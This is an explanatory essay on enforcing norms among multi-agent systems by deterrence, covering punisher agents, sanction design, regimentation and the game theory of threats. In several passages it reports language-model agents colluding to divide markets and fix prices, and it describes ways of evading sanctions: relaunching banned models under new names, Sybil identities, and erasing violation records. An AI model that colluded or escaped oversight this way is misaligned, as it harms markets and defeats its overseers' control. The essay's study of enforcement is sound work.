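# Enforcing norms by deterrence in multi-agent systems: how a designer's threat can steer agents it cannot command

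## Systems in which the designer controls only some agents

In a multi-agent system, several autonomous agents, such as robots, trading programs or language models that carry out tasks, act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Often the designer, who sets up the system, writes only some of the agents, or controls only the rules and payoffs, and the other agents belong to people with their own goals. One way to steer those other agents is to enforce a norm by deterrence. The designer sets a penalty for breaking a rule, makes it known in advance, and relies on the agents' self-interest to make them comply.

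*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) illustrates the problem with a warehouse. A designer builds robots that use and maintain the warehouse, and robots from other makers come in to fetch equipment. To keep the robots out of each other's way, the designer introduces traffic rules and a rule that every robot must return each tool to its storage place after use. The designer's robots are programmed to always follow these rules, and for a while the other robots follow them too. Then a new maker, whose bosses want better performance, builds a robot that ignores the rules whenever this saves time. This robot finishes sooner because it doesn't return tools, but other robots fail at their tasks because the tools they need are missing. The new robot still benefits from the return rule, since it finds tools in place only because the other robots put them back.

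The designer can reprogram its own robots but not the new one. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that some of the designer's robots be "hardwired" to punish any robot that deviates from the rules, and that every maker be told this. A maker who cares only about performance will then work out that the punishment outweighs the benefit of breaking the rules, and will build a robot that complies. If the scheme works as intended, no robot breaks the rules, so none is ever punished.

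A *controllable agent* is one whose program the designer writes, and an *uncontrolled agent* is one whose behaviour the designer can influence but not dictate. A *norm* is a rule about how agents ought to act that they are able to break, and a "social law" is a norm that the designer chooses in advance, like the one about tools. A designer who locks the exit until every tool is back makes violation impossible and needs no threat. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) and related work call this regimentation. An agent that breaks a norm is a *violator*. (The 1996 paper uses the term "malicious agent", but a violator need not intend harm.) A *sanction* is a consequence that the designer attaches to a violation, such as a fine, a lost deposit, a lower reputation or exclusion. A *punisher* is a controllable agent programmed to lower violators' payoffs. *Deterrence* is the prevention of violations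 because agents expect a sanction.

### The warehouse as a game

Game theory describes such a situation by listing each agent's possible actions and assigning each agent a *payoff* for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. Brafman and Tennenholtz model a population whose members repeatedly meet at random and play the same small game each time. Their main example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player gains by exploiting the other's cooperation, but if both try it, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Here are Brafman and Tennenholtz's payoffs with warehouse labels added, robot A's payoff first in each cell.

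| | B returns tools | B keeps tools |
|---|---|---|
| **A returns tools** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **A keeps tools** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

If both robots return their tools, each gets 2. The sum of 4 is the highest in the table, so the designer picks that outcome as the social law. But returning tools is never a *best reply*, the action that earns an agent the most given what the others do. Keeping them earns 10 instead of 2 against a robot that returns its tools, and −5 instead of −10 against a robot that keeps them. The game therefore has only one *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. In that equilibrium, both robots keep their tools and each gets −5.

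A robot that does not know whom it will meet has to go by its *expected payoff*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that three quarters of the robots in the warehouse always return tools, and the rest are punishers, which respond to a violator by keeping tools themselves. A violator can then expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−5) = 6.25 per meeting. Compliance earns only 2, so there are too few punishers to deter a selfish robot. More punishers would lower the violator's expected payoff, and once it falls below 2, a selfish robot does best by returning its tools (a later section calculates how many punishers this takes).

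Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that deterrence can work even if the robots are not clever, as long as their makers design them to serve the makers' own advantage. A maker, rather than the robot, may therefore weigh the threat months before the robot enters the building, so the system's designer has to make the threat known to the maker by then.

### What a threat needs

A threat changes an agent's best reply only if four conditions hold. First, the punishment must leave the violator worse off than compliance would have. A robot that borrows one tool and then leaves the warehouse for good is not deterred by punishers it will never meet. Second, there must be a real chance of detection, because the size of the penalty hardly matters if nobody can tell which robot left the drill on the floor. Third, the agent or its maker must believe that the designer will carry out the punishment. Fourth,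 the agent must respond to expected loss.

Research on human crime shows how easily these conditions fail. The US National Academies, in *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration* (2014), observe that a severe sanction cannot deter without some probability that it will be imposed. That probability is low. American victims report only about half of all crimes to the police, and police make about one arrest for every four reported robberies. Offenders often do not know what the penalty is, so they cannot take it into account. Others are unable to reason about it when they offend. In one survey of state prison inmates, 32 percent said they had been high on drugs at the time of their crime.

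The same review describes a more encouraging case, an experiment in Hawaii in which people on probation took regular drug tests and knew that each failure would almost certainly bring a short confinement of one or two days. They failed far fewer tests than a comparison group. The review cautions that nobody had yet repeated the result outside rural Hawaii and that the participants may have been responding more to an authority figure than to the threat.

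Software agents may not meet the last condition more reliably than people do, even though they do not act out of anger. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in a public goods game, in which four players decide over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common pot. In one version, players could also pay to sanction each other after seeing the contributions. This option raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens among humans, but it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the language models, depending on the model.

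However, the models were not necessarily indifferent to losses. At the intermediate sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), players who contributed more also received more punishment, so an agent that responded to expected loss would have had a reason to contribute less. The players themselves imposed the sanctions in this game, and they punished the wrong players. A designer with its own punishers could at least try to avoid this failure.

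### Deterrence and incapacitation

A sanction can also reduce violations without deterring anyone. If the designer bars the new robot from the warehouse, it will leave no more tools lying about, whatever its maker thinks of the ban. This is *incapacitation*: preventing further violations by removing or restricting the violator. Criminologists have long kept the two apart. The National Academies define incapacitation as the crimes averted by physically isolating offenders while they are in prison, and general deterrence as the effect of the threat on people at large. (They reserve "specific deterrence" for the effect that undergoing a punishment has on the same person's later conduct.)

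Incapacitation works even on an agent that responds to nothing, but the designer has to catch each violator, and can do so only after a first violation. Deterrence can prevent violations by agents the designer never catches, and it takes few resources if the threat is effective, but it fails completely on agents that do not weigh the threat. Counting violations with and without sanctions does not show whether incapacitation or deterrence caused the difference.

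Kessler and Levitt's *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* separates the two effects by studying laws that add years to a prison term the offender would have served anyway. For the first few years such a law keeps nobody in prison who would otherwise be free, so any immediate drop in crime must come from deterrence. They applied this method to California's Proposition 8 of 1982, and their working paper reports that the crimes it covered fell by more than 10 percent in the first year relative to similar crimes outside the law. The National Academies cite a later version with a much smaller figure, 4 percent, and report a serious challenge to the study. Kessler and Levitt had used data from alternate years; critics who used every year found that the covered crimes were already falling at the same rate before the law passed. Levitt has replied, but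 the size of the effect remains in doubt. The method is still sound in principle, and it also applies to artificial agents, since a designer can measure their behaviour after announcing the sanction but before removing any of them.

Many sanctions for AI agents both deter violations and make them harder to commit. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort these sanctions into penalties on an agent's reward or score, restrictions on its capabilities (such as cutting off its communication channels or access to tools), and limits on its participation, up to permanent exclusion. A score penalty can only work by changing what the agent does next, whereas a restriction or exclusion also removes the means or opportunity to offend. But software is much harder to confine than a person. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer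 can slightly alter a sanctioned model and relaunch it as a new one, which undoes the exclusion and, if developers know this beforehand, also weakens the threat of it.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied price-fixing by having pairs of language models run competing firms in a simulated market. Firms left to themselves in this market tend to divide the products between them. A monitoring program could issue warnings, deduct fines from profits, or suspend a firm, which forced its output to zero. With the program in place, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. Over 90 runs the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, so suspensions can hardly account for most of the improvement. The fines and warnings presumably did, by changing what the firms expected to earn. Even so, 81 of the 90 runs saw at least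 one enforcement action, so the program fell short of the ideal case, in which the threat alone suffices.

Even a complete absence of punishment may not mean that deterrence worked. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) simulates a shared knowledge base with an escalating ladder of sanctions, and no agent in any run did enough to trigger one. The paper explains that the runs were too short for agents to build up enough violations, and that a separate reputation system had already reduced the influence of misbehaving agents before they reached the threshold. The ladder's deterrent effect therefore remains unverified.

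### Where the idea came from

The theory of threats used here goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 paper *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling distinguished threats to do what one would want to do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked, from threats to do what one would not want to do even if the other side defied them, such as ramming a car that does not give way. The second kind of threat works by being believed, and if it works, nobody has to carry it out. The person making it therefore gains by binding themselves in advance and making sure that the other side has received the message. The hardwired warehouse robots are literally bound in this way, since they cannot relent.

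*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gives an account of the party under threat. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, and the number of offences depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Because enforcement is expensive, Becker also asked how many offences a society should tolerate. Any designer with a limited budget for monitoring will face the same question.

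Computer scientists studied coordination before they turned to punishment. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) were thinking of projects like one at Stanford that planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could write all the programs, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. They proposed a set of laws fixed in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. The simplest law they analyse sends every robot around a grid along one snaking route, and they prove that no two robots will ever collide if all of them obey it. At the end of the paper they ask, "How vulnerable is the society to rogue agents?"

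Brafman and Tennenholtz took up that question a year later. They borrowed the division of agents into controllable and uncontrolled from control theory, which distinguishes events that a system's designer can control from events that it cannot. They took threats and deterrence from political science, citing Schelling. They do not cite Becker, although their violator reasons much as Becker's offender does. They contributed the treatment of the threat as an engineering problem, asking in particular how few reliable punishers a designer needs. To make this tractable, they assumed that punishers never malfunction, that violators act alone, and that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. The second half of their paper drops the more basic assumption that the uncontrolled agent understands the threat, and considers an agent that learns the consequences of an action only by trying it.

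## Choosing which rules to enforce by sanction

The designer has to decide whether a rule needs a sanction before devising one. It can regiment some rules, making them impossible to break, and choose others that agents will follow out of self-interest. Only the remaining rules need sanctions.

Suppose software agents sell two products for competing firms in an online market. The designer, who runs the market, wants no firm to offer more than 100 units in a round, and no two firms to divide the market by each leaving one product to the other. The designer can regiment the cap with a line of code that rejects larger offers. The ban on dividing the market is harder to regiment because no single offer breaks it. A firm that sells only product 1 this week may simply be good at making it. A division becomes visible only after many rounds, as a pattern in what both firms sold and did not sell.

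Human managers divide markets too. Idowu and colleagues cite the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, which the European Commission fined a combined 329 million euros in 2025. The companies had divided geographic markets between themselves, shared commercially sensitive information and agreed not to poach each other's employees.

### Making a violation impossible

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-agent Systems*, describe two ways to regiment a norm. The designer can build the norm into the agents' decision-making, which is possible only for agents the designer can control. The designer can also have the environment ignore forbidden actions or undo their effects. The second way also works on agents the designer can't control, but only if their actions take effect through something the designer runs, as offers do in the online market.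 Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the duty to return library books within two weeks as an example of a norm that nobody can regiment, since a library doesn't control the books in its readers' homes.

Undoing an action is less restrictive than preventing it. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with a rule against throwing a six. The only way to prevent sixes is to forbid throwing the die. A system that can roll back events can let agents throw the die and cancel any sixes. Databases handle conflicting updates similarly. But the market's designer could hardly roll back twelve rounds of trading, since buyers and other firms would already have acted on the prices.

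A more intrusive program might still regiment the ban on dividing the market. Alechina and colleagues describe monitors that halt a system before a forbidden action, and more powerful monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. The firms divide the market by not selling, so suppressing offers would not help. The monitor would have to insert offers on the firms' behalf, and their owners would then no longer be running their own businesses.

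A sanction may be preferable even when regimentation is possible. Grossi and colleagues point out that whoever writes a norm cannot foresee every circumstance, so it can be better to let agents break it when the situation calls for it. If a fire closes one supplier's factory, a hard cap stops the other firms from filling the gap, but a firm that faces only a fine can pay it and deliver. However, regimentation protects against mistakes as well as deliberate violations, and it also works on agents that would ignore a threat.

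The choice also depends on cost. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes restrictions with a one-time cost from restrictions that cost something each time they apply. A cap written into the market's software is close to the first kind, while a cap that requires a person to review every large offer is closer to the second. Some designers cannot block actions at all. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) studies one who can only change what the agents stand to gain.

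### Rules that agents keep in their own interest

A rule needs no enforcement if agents gain nothing by breaking it. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) defines such rules for cautious agents, which judge each action by its worst possible payoff. This reasonably describes an agent whose owner has promised a customer a minimum result.

Suppose that agent 1 can choose from a set of actions S and agent 2 from a set T, and that a social law allows only the smaller sets S′ and T′. Let G(s) be the lowest payoff agent 1 can get from action s when agent 2 obeys the law, and define G for agent 2 in the same way. Tennenholtz calls the law *useful* if each agent has an allowed action that guarantees it at least q, a payoff the designer fixes beforehand. A useful law is *quasi-stable* if neither agent has a forbidden action with a higher G than its best allowed action.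 It is *stable* if, in addition, each agent has the same guarantee whichever allowed action it picks.

For instance, suppose two robots can each work in the left or the right corridor. Robot A works better near robot B's lamp, while B works better alone. If they choose the same corridor, A gets 3 and B gets 1; if they choose different ones, A gets 1 and B gets 3. Either robot can also block the doorway, which gives both 0. A law against blocking the doorway is stable because each robot gets at least 1 in either corridor if both obey, while a robot that blocks the doorway gets 0.

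A more specific rule that assigned each robot a corridor would fail here, because one robot would get 1 and could get 3 by moving to the other corridor. Tennenholtz calls a rule that assigns one action to each agent a *convention*, and shows that some games have a stable social law but no stable convention. A designer who wants a self-enforcing rule may therefore do well to forbid only harmful actions.

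Some games have no stable law. In the warehouse game, the only law that guarantees both robots a payoff of 2 is that both must return their tools, but a robot that breaks it gets 10 if the other obeys. A rule can be unstable even if everyone benefits from it. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Normative System Games*, consider two agents that each want to hold the same resource. Under a norm that forbids either of them to keep it for two steps in a row, both reach a goal two places higher on their list of priorities than without the norm. But if one agent obeys, the other can rise three places by keeping the resource. They call the norm *individually rational*, since both agents prefer it to having no norm, but full compliance is not an equilibrium.

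Tennenholtz proves that finding a stable law is also intractable in general, though he identifies a restricted class of games in which a computer can do it efficiently. When no acceptable stable law exists and the designer cannot make violations impossible, the designer has to change the agents' payoffs. A sanction does this if the system can observe the violation.

### How to write a norm down

To enforce a norm automatically, the designer has to state it precisely enough for a program to detect violations. The statement has to specify whom the norm binds, when it applies, what they must or must not do, and what happens if they violate it. The two rules of the online market might be stated as follows.

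| | Cap on quantity | Ban on dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Any firm | Any two firms |
| **Condition** | When it makes an offer | While both are able to supply both products |
| **What** | Must not offer more than 100 units | Must not each leave one product to the other for twelve rounds in a row |
| **Or else** | The market rejects the offer | Each firm pays a fine |

Alechina and colleagues classify norms by what a program has to inspect to find a violation: a state (a car is standing where it must not park), an action (an offer of 120 units) or a path, meaning a sequence of states over time. The ban on dividing the market is a path-based norm, and it has to specify a number of rounds, here twelve. If it required only that each firm sell the other product *eventually*, a monitor could never establish a violation, because the firm could still sell it later.

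In the notation that Alechina and colleagues use, a conditional obligation has four parts: a condition, the state that the agent must bring about, a deadline and a sanction. The obligation comes into force when the condition holds and stays in force even if the condition later lapses. The agent complies by bringing about the required state before the deadline; otherwise, the sanction applies. A norm can also specify what an agent must do after a violation. In one of their examples, a customer has to pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay it with 5 percent interest within 15 days, or else with 10 percent within a month.

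Many systems define a violation and its consequence in separate rules. In Bulling and Dastani's *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011), for example, a *counts-as rule* classifies parking without paying as a parking violation, and a *sanction rule* imposes a fine of 50 euros for parking violations. A designer who finds the fine ineffective can then raise it, or replace it with a wheel clamp, without changing the definition of the violation.

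A separate sanction rule can also make exceptions. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language in which sanction rules have their own conditions. In the paper's example, an agent called alice has three seconds to complete a task. If alice fails, the program creates a fine unless alice is in an emergency. The designer still has to anticipate the emergency, but can excuse the violation without abolishing the duty.

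### Software that executes norms

An *electronic institution* is a software environment through which agents must deal with one another, much as bidders at an auction must go through the auctioneer. AMELI, a well-known example, runs institutions specified by a designer in a modelling language called ISLANDER. It uses regimentation, which means that agents can take only the actions the institution's rules allow. Alechina and colleagues note that AMELI's norms cover only communication between agents. AMELI could reject an oversized offer, but regimentation would not make two firms submit the offers the designer wants.

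García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, propose a rule language that explicitly records and manages agents' permissions, prohibitions and obligations. In 2OPL, a language for programming organisations of agents, norms can be either regimented or backed by sanctions. Its interpreter repeatedly observes the agents' actions, works out their effects, checks the result against the norms and imposes any sanctions that follow. In the online market, such an interpreter could reject an oversized offer immediately, add each round's sales to a record, and fine two firms once it has recorded twelve divided rounds.

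An agent assigned to carry out a sanction may fail to do so. In the example by Yan and colleagues, an agent called bob has two seconds to collect the fine from alice, and the system removes bob if it does not. The duty to punish is then also a norm with a sanction. Grossi and colleagues observe that this can continue indefinitely, with each new enforcer needing another norm, unless the designer regiments or automates the last level. Brafman and Tennenholtz do this with hardwired punishers, which must punish uncontrolled robots that choose to break the rules.

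### Working out what a sanction will change

*Mechanism design*, a branch of game theory, is the search for rules under which self-interested players will produce an outcome the designer wants. Bulling and Dastani (2016) apply it to norms and sanctions in *Norm-based mechanism design*. They ask whether a given set of these has the effect the designer expects on rational agents, and whether any set exists that would.

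In the method from their 2011 paper, the designer first describes the environment as a game, listing its possible states and how the agents' joint actions lead from one to the next. Each agent has a ranked list of descriptions of how events might unfold, each with a number, and its payoff is the number for the first description that comes true. Adding norms and sanctions changes which facts hold in some states, and so can change the payoffs. The norms *implement* the designer's goal if the goal holds in every Nash equilibrium of the changed game.

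Suppose two firms in the online market each choose a policy for the whole period, either to stay out of the other's product or to compete in both. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B stays out | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 8, 8 | 4, 6 |
| **A competes** | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both firms compete and one where both stay out. A firm that deviates alone would see its payoff fall from 5 to 4 in the first and from 8 to 6 in the second. The designer wants both firms to compete but cannot rely on them to choose it.

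The designer now adds a counts-as rule that classifies a divided market as a violation, and a sanction rule that fines both firms 3 for it. If both stay out, each gets 8 − 3 = 5, and either could get 6 by competing instead. Mutual competition is then the only equilibrium, so the norms implement the designer's goal. The fine has to exceed 2, the amount a firm would otherwise lose by being the first to compete, assuming that the market detects every division, as it does in the model.

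In Bulling and Dastani's example, the sanction actually works by regimentation. Two agents each show heads or tails. The designer wants to prevent the coins from differing, but both agents gain when they do. Without norms, the only equilibria are the two in which the coins differ. The sanction rule changes a fact about the state that mismatched coins lead to. The model then no longer contains the original state, so the agents can no longer perform the actions that led to it. The only equilibria are now those in which the coins match.

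This example also shows how much power the model gives the designer. Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that norms which can rewrite any fact can steer agents almost arbitrarily, and they suggest limiting the facts a norm may change. A market operator, for example, can change a firm's account balance but not its production costs. A sanction has no effect on an agent whose preferences do not depend on anything the sanction changes. The definition of implementation is also satisfied trivially if the changed game has no equilibrium, because the goal then holds in "every" equilibrium. A designer should therefore check that at least one equilibrium exists.

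Such checks are easy for two firms with two policies each, but they quickly get harder as the system grows. The *polynomial hierarchy* classifies such problems by how they alternate between "there is" and "for all". Its first level includes NP, the problems of the form "is there a solution that passes a quick test?". Bulling and Dastani prove that checking a given set of norms is complete for the second level (Π₂ᵖ), meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. The question is whether *for every* combination of strategies that misses the goal, *there is* an agent that would gain by deviating. Deciding whether any suitable set of norms exists adds another "there is" at the front, and is complete for the third level (Σ₃ᵖ).

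Ågotnes and colleagues make the designer's problems easier by requiring less of a norm. In their model, each agent decides only whether to comply, and the designer asks only whether full compliance is an equilibrium. Checking this for a given norm takes polynomial time, and deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete. But the test does not rule out other equilibria in which agents violate the norm. In the market game with the fine of 1, mutual competition is an equilibrium, so the norm would pass even though the firms could go on dividing the market.

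These results describe the worst case, so a designer may still be able to analyse a small or well-structured system. For larger systems, searching through all possible norms is likely to take too long, so designers should probably propose a few plausible sanctions and check each one.

### Sanctions for AI agents

A fine works only if the agent or its owner cares about money. Idowu and colleagues give more detail on how a designer could sanction an AI agent. If the agent learns from a numerical reward, the designer can deduct reward for collusion, including at earlier steps that contributed to the outcome. This suits path-based norms, since the round in which a market division becomes provable is no worse than the eleven before it. For language models, they suggest giving collusive outputs lower scores, or rejecting them and making the model write new ones. Rejection is closer to regimentation,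 because the offending output never takes effect. A platform could also keep a trust score for each agent and select agents with low scores less often for valuable transactions.

Besides cutting off communication or tools, a designer can limit how far ahead an agent plans or remove its access to shared memory. A designer can also restrict an agent's participation without banning it permanently. Under *soft exclusion*, the agent keeps working but has fewer partners, is kept out of valuable transactions and is monitored more closely. *Hard exclusion* removes it for a fixed period, much as the World Bank barred the company Colas Madagascar for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airport project. Idowu and colleagues suggest that every type of sanction could escalate after repeated violations.

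A 2024 simulation by Chica and others suggests that score penalties can work. Pricing programs on competing platforms learned to keep prices high without any agreement. The experimenters then added a penalty to the learning rule whenever a platform's price rose above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as they increased the penalty, and came close to zero when it was large. Such a penalty requires no proof that the programs coordinated, but it would also fall on a firm whose prices are high because its costs are high.

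Agents that fear sanctions may also give up legitimate cooperation, a broader danger that Idowu and colleagues call a *chilling effect*. This is a serious problem for the ban on dividing the market, because two firms that each specialise in what they make best produce the same sales record as two firms that collude. Idowu and colleagues add that it is hard to tell harmful coordination from useful coordination with current detection methods.

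Idowu and colleagues consider attribution the main difficulty. Investigators of a human cartel can trace decisions to particular people, but nobody can easily say which of a model's weights or training episodes produced a collusive strategy, or whether the model meant to coordinate. A designer could avoid the question by sanctioning whoever deploys the agent. This would also make it less useful to relaunch a banned model under a new name, since the owner would stay the same. Australian courts did something similar when two waste companies fixed prices, fining the companies and banning their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. But those executives had agreed to the higher prices, whereas Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions without clear attribution may unfairly punish organisations for behaviour they never programmed.

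## Punishing violators through the designer's own agents

A designer can fine an agent only if it has access to the agent's money, and can lower the agent's score only if it runs the agent's training or the platform. The warehouse designer can do neither to another maker's robot. But its own robots meet that robot every day, and what they do affects how much that robot earns. Brafman and Tennenholtz worked out how much a designer can achieve through its own agents alone.

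In the random-meeting model, every pair of the n agents is equally likely to play the next game. The designer chooses a norm that is *efficient*, meaning that its combination of actions has the highest possible sum of payoffs. Because each agent is equally likely to play either role, no other rule that all agents followed could give any of them a higher expected payoff. The designer programs p agents as punishers, which follow the norm until they see or hear of a violation and then punish that violator whenever they meet it. Other law-abiding agents always follow the norm.

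### The harshest punishment

A punisher facing a violator disregards its own payoff and tries to make the violator's as low as possible, while the violator tries to make it as high as possible. This turns the meeting into a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. To write this game down, Brafman and Tennenholtz delete the punisher's payoffs from the original table and put the violator's payoffs, with the sign reversed, in their place. They call the result the *projected game*. For the warehouse it looks like this:

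| | Violator returns tools | Violator keeps tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher returns tools** | −2 | −10 |
| **Punisher keeps tools** | 10 | 5 |

The punisher wants a high number and the violator wants a low one. The punisher gets a higher number in both columns by keeping its tools. The violator then does better by keeping its tools too, because it loses 5 instead of 10. The equilibrium is the bottom right cell, so a violator gets −5 whenever it meets a punisher.

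Theorem 1 of the paper states that the punisher's equilibrium strategy in the projected game is always the harshest punishment it can guarantee. By the definition of an equilibrium, the violator cannot get more than its equilibrium payoff against this strategy, and it can get at least that much against any other by playing its own equilibrium strategy. When the two roles differ, the designer repeats the calculation for each.

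Sometimes the punisher has to be unpredictable. Suppose a violator wants to use one of two loading bays, worth 6 and 3 to it, and a punisher can make one of them worthless by blocking it. If the punisher always blocks the better bay, the violator uses the other and gets 3. If the punisher chooses at random, blocking the better bay with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, the violator can expect only 6 × 1/3 = 2 from the better bay and 3 × 2/3 = 2 from the other. If compliance earns 3, violating is worse than complying only under the random punishment.

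In game theory, a player's *minmax* (or minimax) value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can to what they do. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) informally summarises the *folk theorem*, in which this value is central: if a game repeats forever, any achievable outcome that gives every player more than its minmax value is the outcome of some equilibrium. The threats in the folk theorem come from ordinary self-interested players, who need a reason to punish, whereas the designer in the 1996 paper hardwires its agents to punish.

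The calculation is easy only when two agents meet. *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) proves that even approximating the minmax value of a three-player game is NP-hard, so a designer whose robots meet in threes may have to settle for a punishment that is harsh enough, but not necessarily the harshest possible. The designer also has to know the violator's payoff from each outcome, or else start from a guess. In *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024), an agent that does not yet know all of its opponent's payoffs computes the minimax strategy from a substitute payoff table and recomputes it whenever play reveals another payoff.

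### How many punishers a norm needs

How often a violator meets a punisher depends on x = p/(n − 1), the share of punishers among the other agents. Let b and b′ be the most a violator can get from a law-abiding agent in the first and second role, and e and e′ what the norm gives each role. Let v and v′ be the equilibrium values of the two projected games, so that a violator gets −v or −v′ from a punisher. Corollary 1 of the paper states that punishers deter violations exactly when

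(1 − x)(b + b′) − x(v + v′) < e + e′.

The left side is twice the violator's expected payoff per meeting, because it adds up the two roles instead of averaging them, and the right side is twice the payoff from complying. Solving for x gives

x > (b + b′ − e − e′) / (b + b′ + v + v′).

In the warehouse game, b and b′ are both 10, v and v′ are both 5, and e and e′ are both 2, so the share of punishers must exceed (20 − 4)/(20 + 10) = 8/15, or about 53 percent. Compared with complying, a violator gains 10 − 2 = 8 when it meets a law-abiding robot and loses 2 − (−5) = 7 when it meets a punisher, so the designer needs more than 8 punishers for every 7 law-abiding robots, which is the same share. If a robot can meet 100 others, 54 of them must be punishers. A violator then expects 0.46 × 10 − 0.54 × 5 = 1.9 per meeting, which is less than the 2 it would get by complying, whereas with 53 punishers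 it would expect 2.05.

These 54 are enough even if some of the other 46 robots also violate the law. Keeping tools earns a robot 8 more than returning them when it meets a law-abiding robot, but only 5 more when it meets another violator, so each additional violator reduces the average gain from violating.

Still, the designer would have to program more than half the robots, and a slim majority would deter violations only weakly. Punishers can't recognise a violator until it has violated once, so a robot's first violation gains it 8 extra at no risk. With 54 punishers, the robot then loses only 0.1 per meeting, so it comes out ahead if it leaves before 80 more meetings. With 60 punishers, it expects 1 per meeting instead of 2, so its initial gain is gone after 8 more meetings.

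### Choosing between efficient norms

The designer can sometimes use fewer punishers by choosing a different norm. Brafman and Tennenholtz change one entry in the warehouse game so that two robots that both return their tools get 0 each instead of 2. If only one robot returns its tools, the payoffs are still 10 and −10, which also add up to 0, so three outcomes are now efficient. The designer can require both robots to return their tools, only the robot in the first role, or only the robot in the second. The table applies Corollary 1 to the first two of these norms.

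| | Both return | First returns, second keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs under the norm (e, e′)** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **Best payoffs against a law-abiding robot (b, b′)** | 10, 10 | −5, 10 |
| **Payoffs against a punisher (−v, −v′)** | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |
| **Share of punishers needed** | more than 20/30 = 2/3 | more than 5/15 = 1/3 |
| **Punishers among 100 others** | 67 | 34 |

Under the one-sided norm, a robot in the second role already does what suits it best, and a robot in the first role can only improve its payoff from −10 to −5 by breaking the norm. Since all efficient norms have the same e + e′ and the same harshest punishment, Brafman and Tennenholtz advise choosing the one with the smallest b + b′.

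However, the one-sided norm is acceptable only because the robots take turns in the two roles. If the robot that arrived first always played the first role, and one maker's robots were always early, those robots would get −10 per meeting by complying. The harshest punishment would leave them with −5, so no number of punishers could deter them. Brafman and Tennenholtz list their assumption that the agents are symmetric among the limits of their model.

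### Punishing no more than necessary

In the warehouse game, punishing a violator doesn't leave the punisher worse off, because a robot that meets a violator loses less by keeping its own tools than by returning them. In other games, the harshest punishment can also cause the punisher large losses or put it in danger. For example, a self-driving car could punish rude drivers by ramming them, but it could be damaged in the crash.

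In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) propose capping the violator's payoff and choosing the strategy that earns the punisher the most while keeping the violator under the cap. They assume the violator will respond as well as it can. For two-player games with alternating moves, they find this strategy by slightly modifying a known efficient algorithm.

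One experiment tested this approach in an online game in which a human driver and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents in each, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. A cautious car backs off when a human pushes onto the bridge, and participants who discovered this tended to push on at every opportunity.

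The minimax punishment would be to block the bridge forever, which would also keep the self-driving car from its destination. Cooper and colleagues instead capped the human's payoff at 2 cents. In the round after it was bullied, the car drove onto the bridge first, held the human up for about 18 seconds and then crossed. If the human behaved, the car went back to cooperating. Among participants who bullied at least once, 14 of 31 who faced this car never bullied it again, compared with none of 16 who faced the cautious car. But the car also honked when it was bullied and while it punished, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

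### When punishers cannot recognise a violator

Corollary 1 assumes that every punisher recognises every past violator. If a punisher recognises violators only some of the time, it behaves like an ordinary law-abiding robot in the other meetings. With 80 percent recognition, the share of punishers the warehouse needs rises from 8/15 (about 53 percent) to 8/15 ÷ 0.8, or two thirds. If punishers recognise violators less than 8/15 of the time, the threat fails even if all the other robots are punishers.

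A software agent that violates a norm can escape recognition by registering again under a new name, which gives it a clean record unless the punishers keep their records by owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *Sybil attacks*, in which one agent poses as many. It reports that researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners.

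Agents may also be able to edit their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models players who meet at random and can erase the evidence of their latest action, much as some restaurants bribe customers to withdraw bad reviews. A single bad act therefore never worsens a player's prospects, and Pei proves that players who stay in the game long enough will almost never cooperate. A designer should therefore keep the violation log where agents cannot change it.

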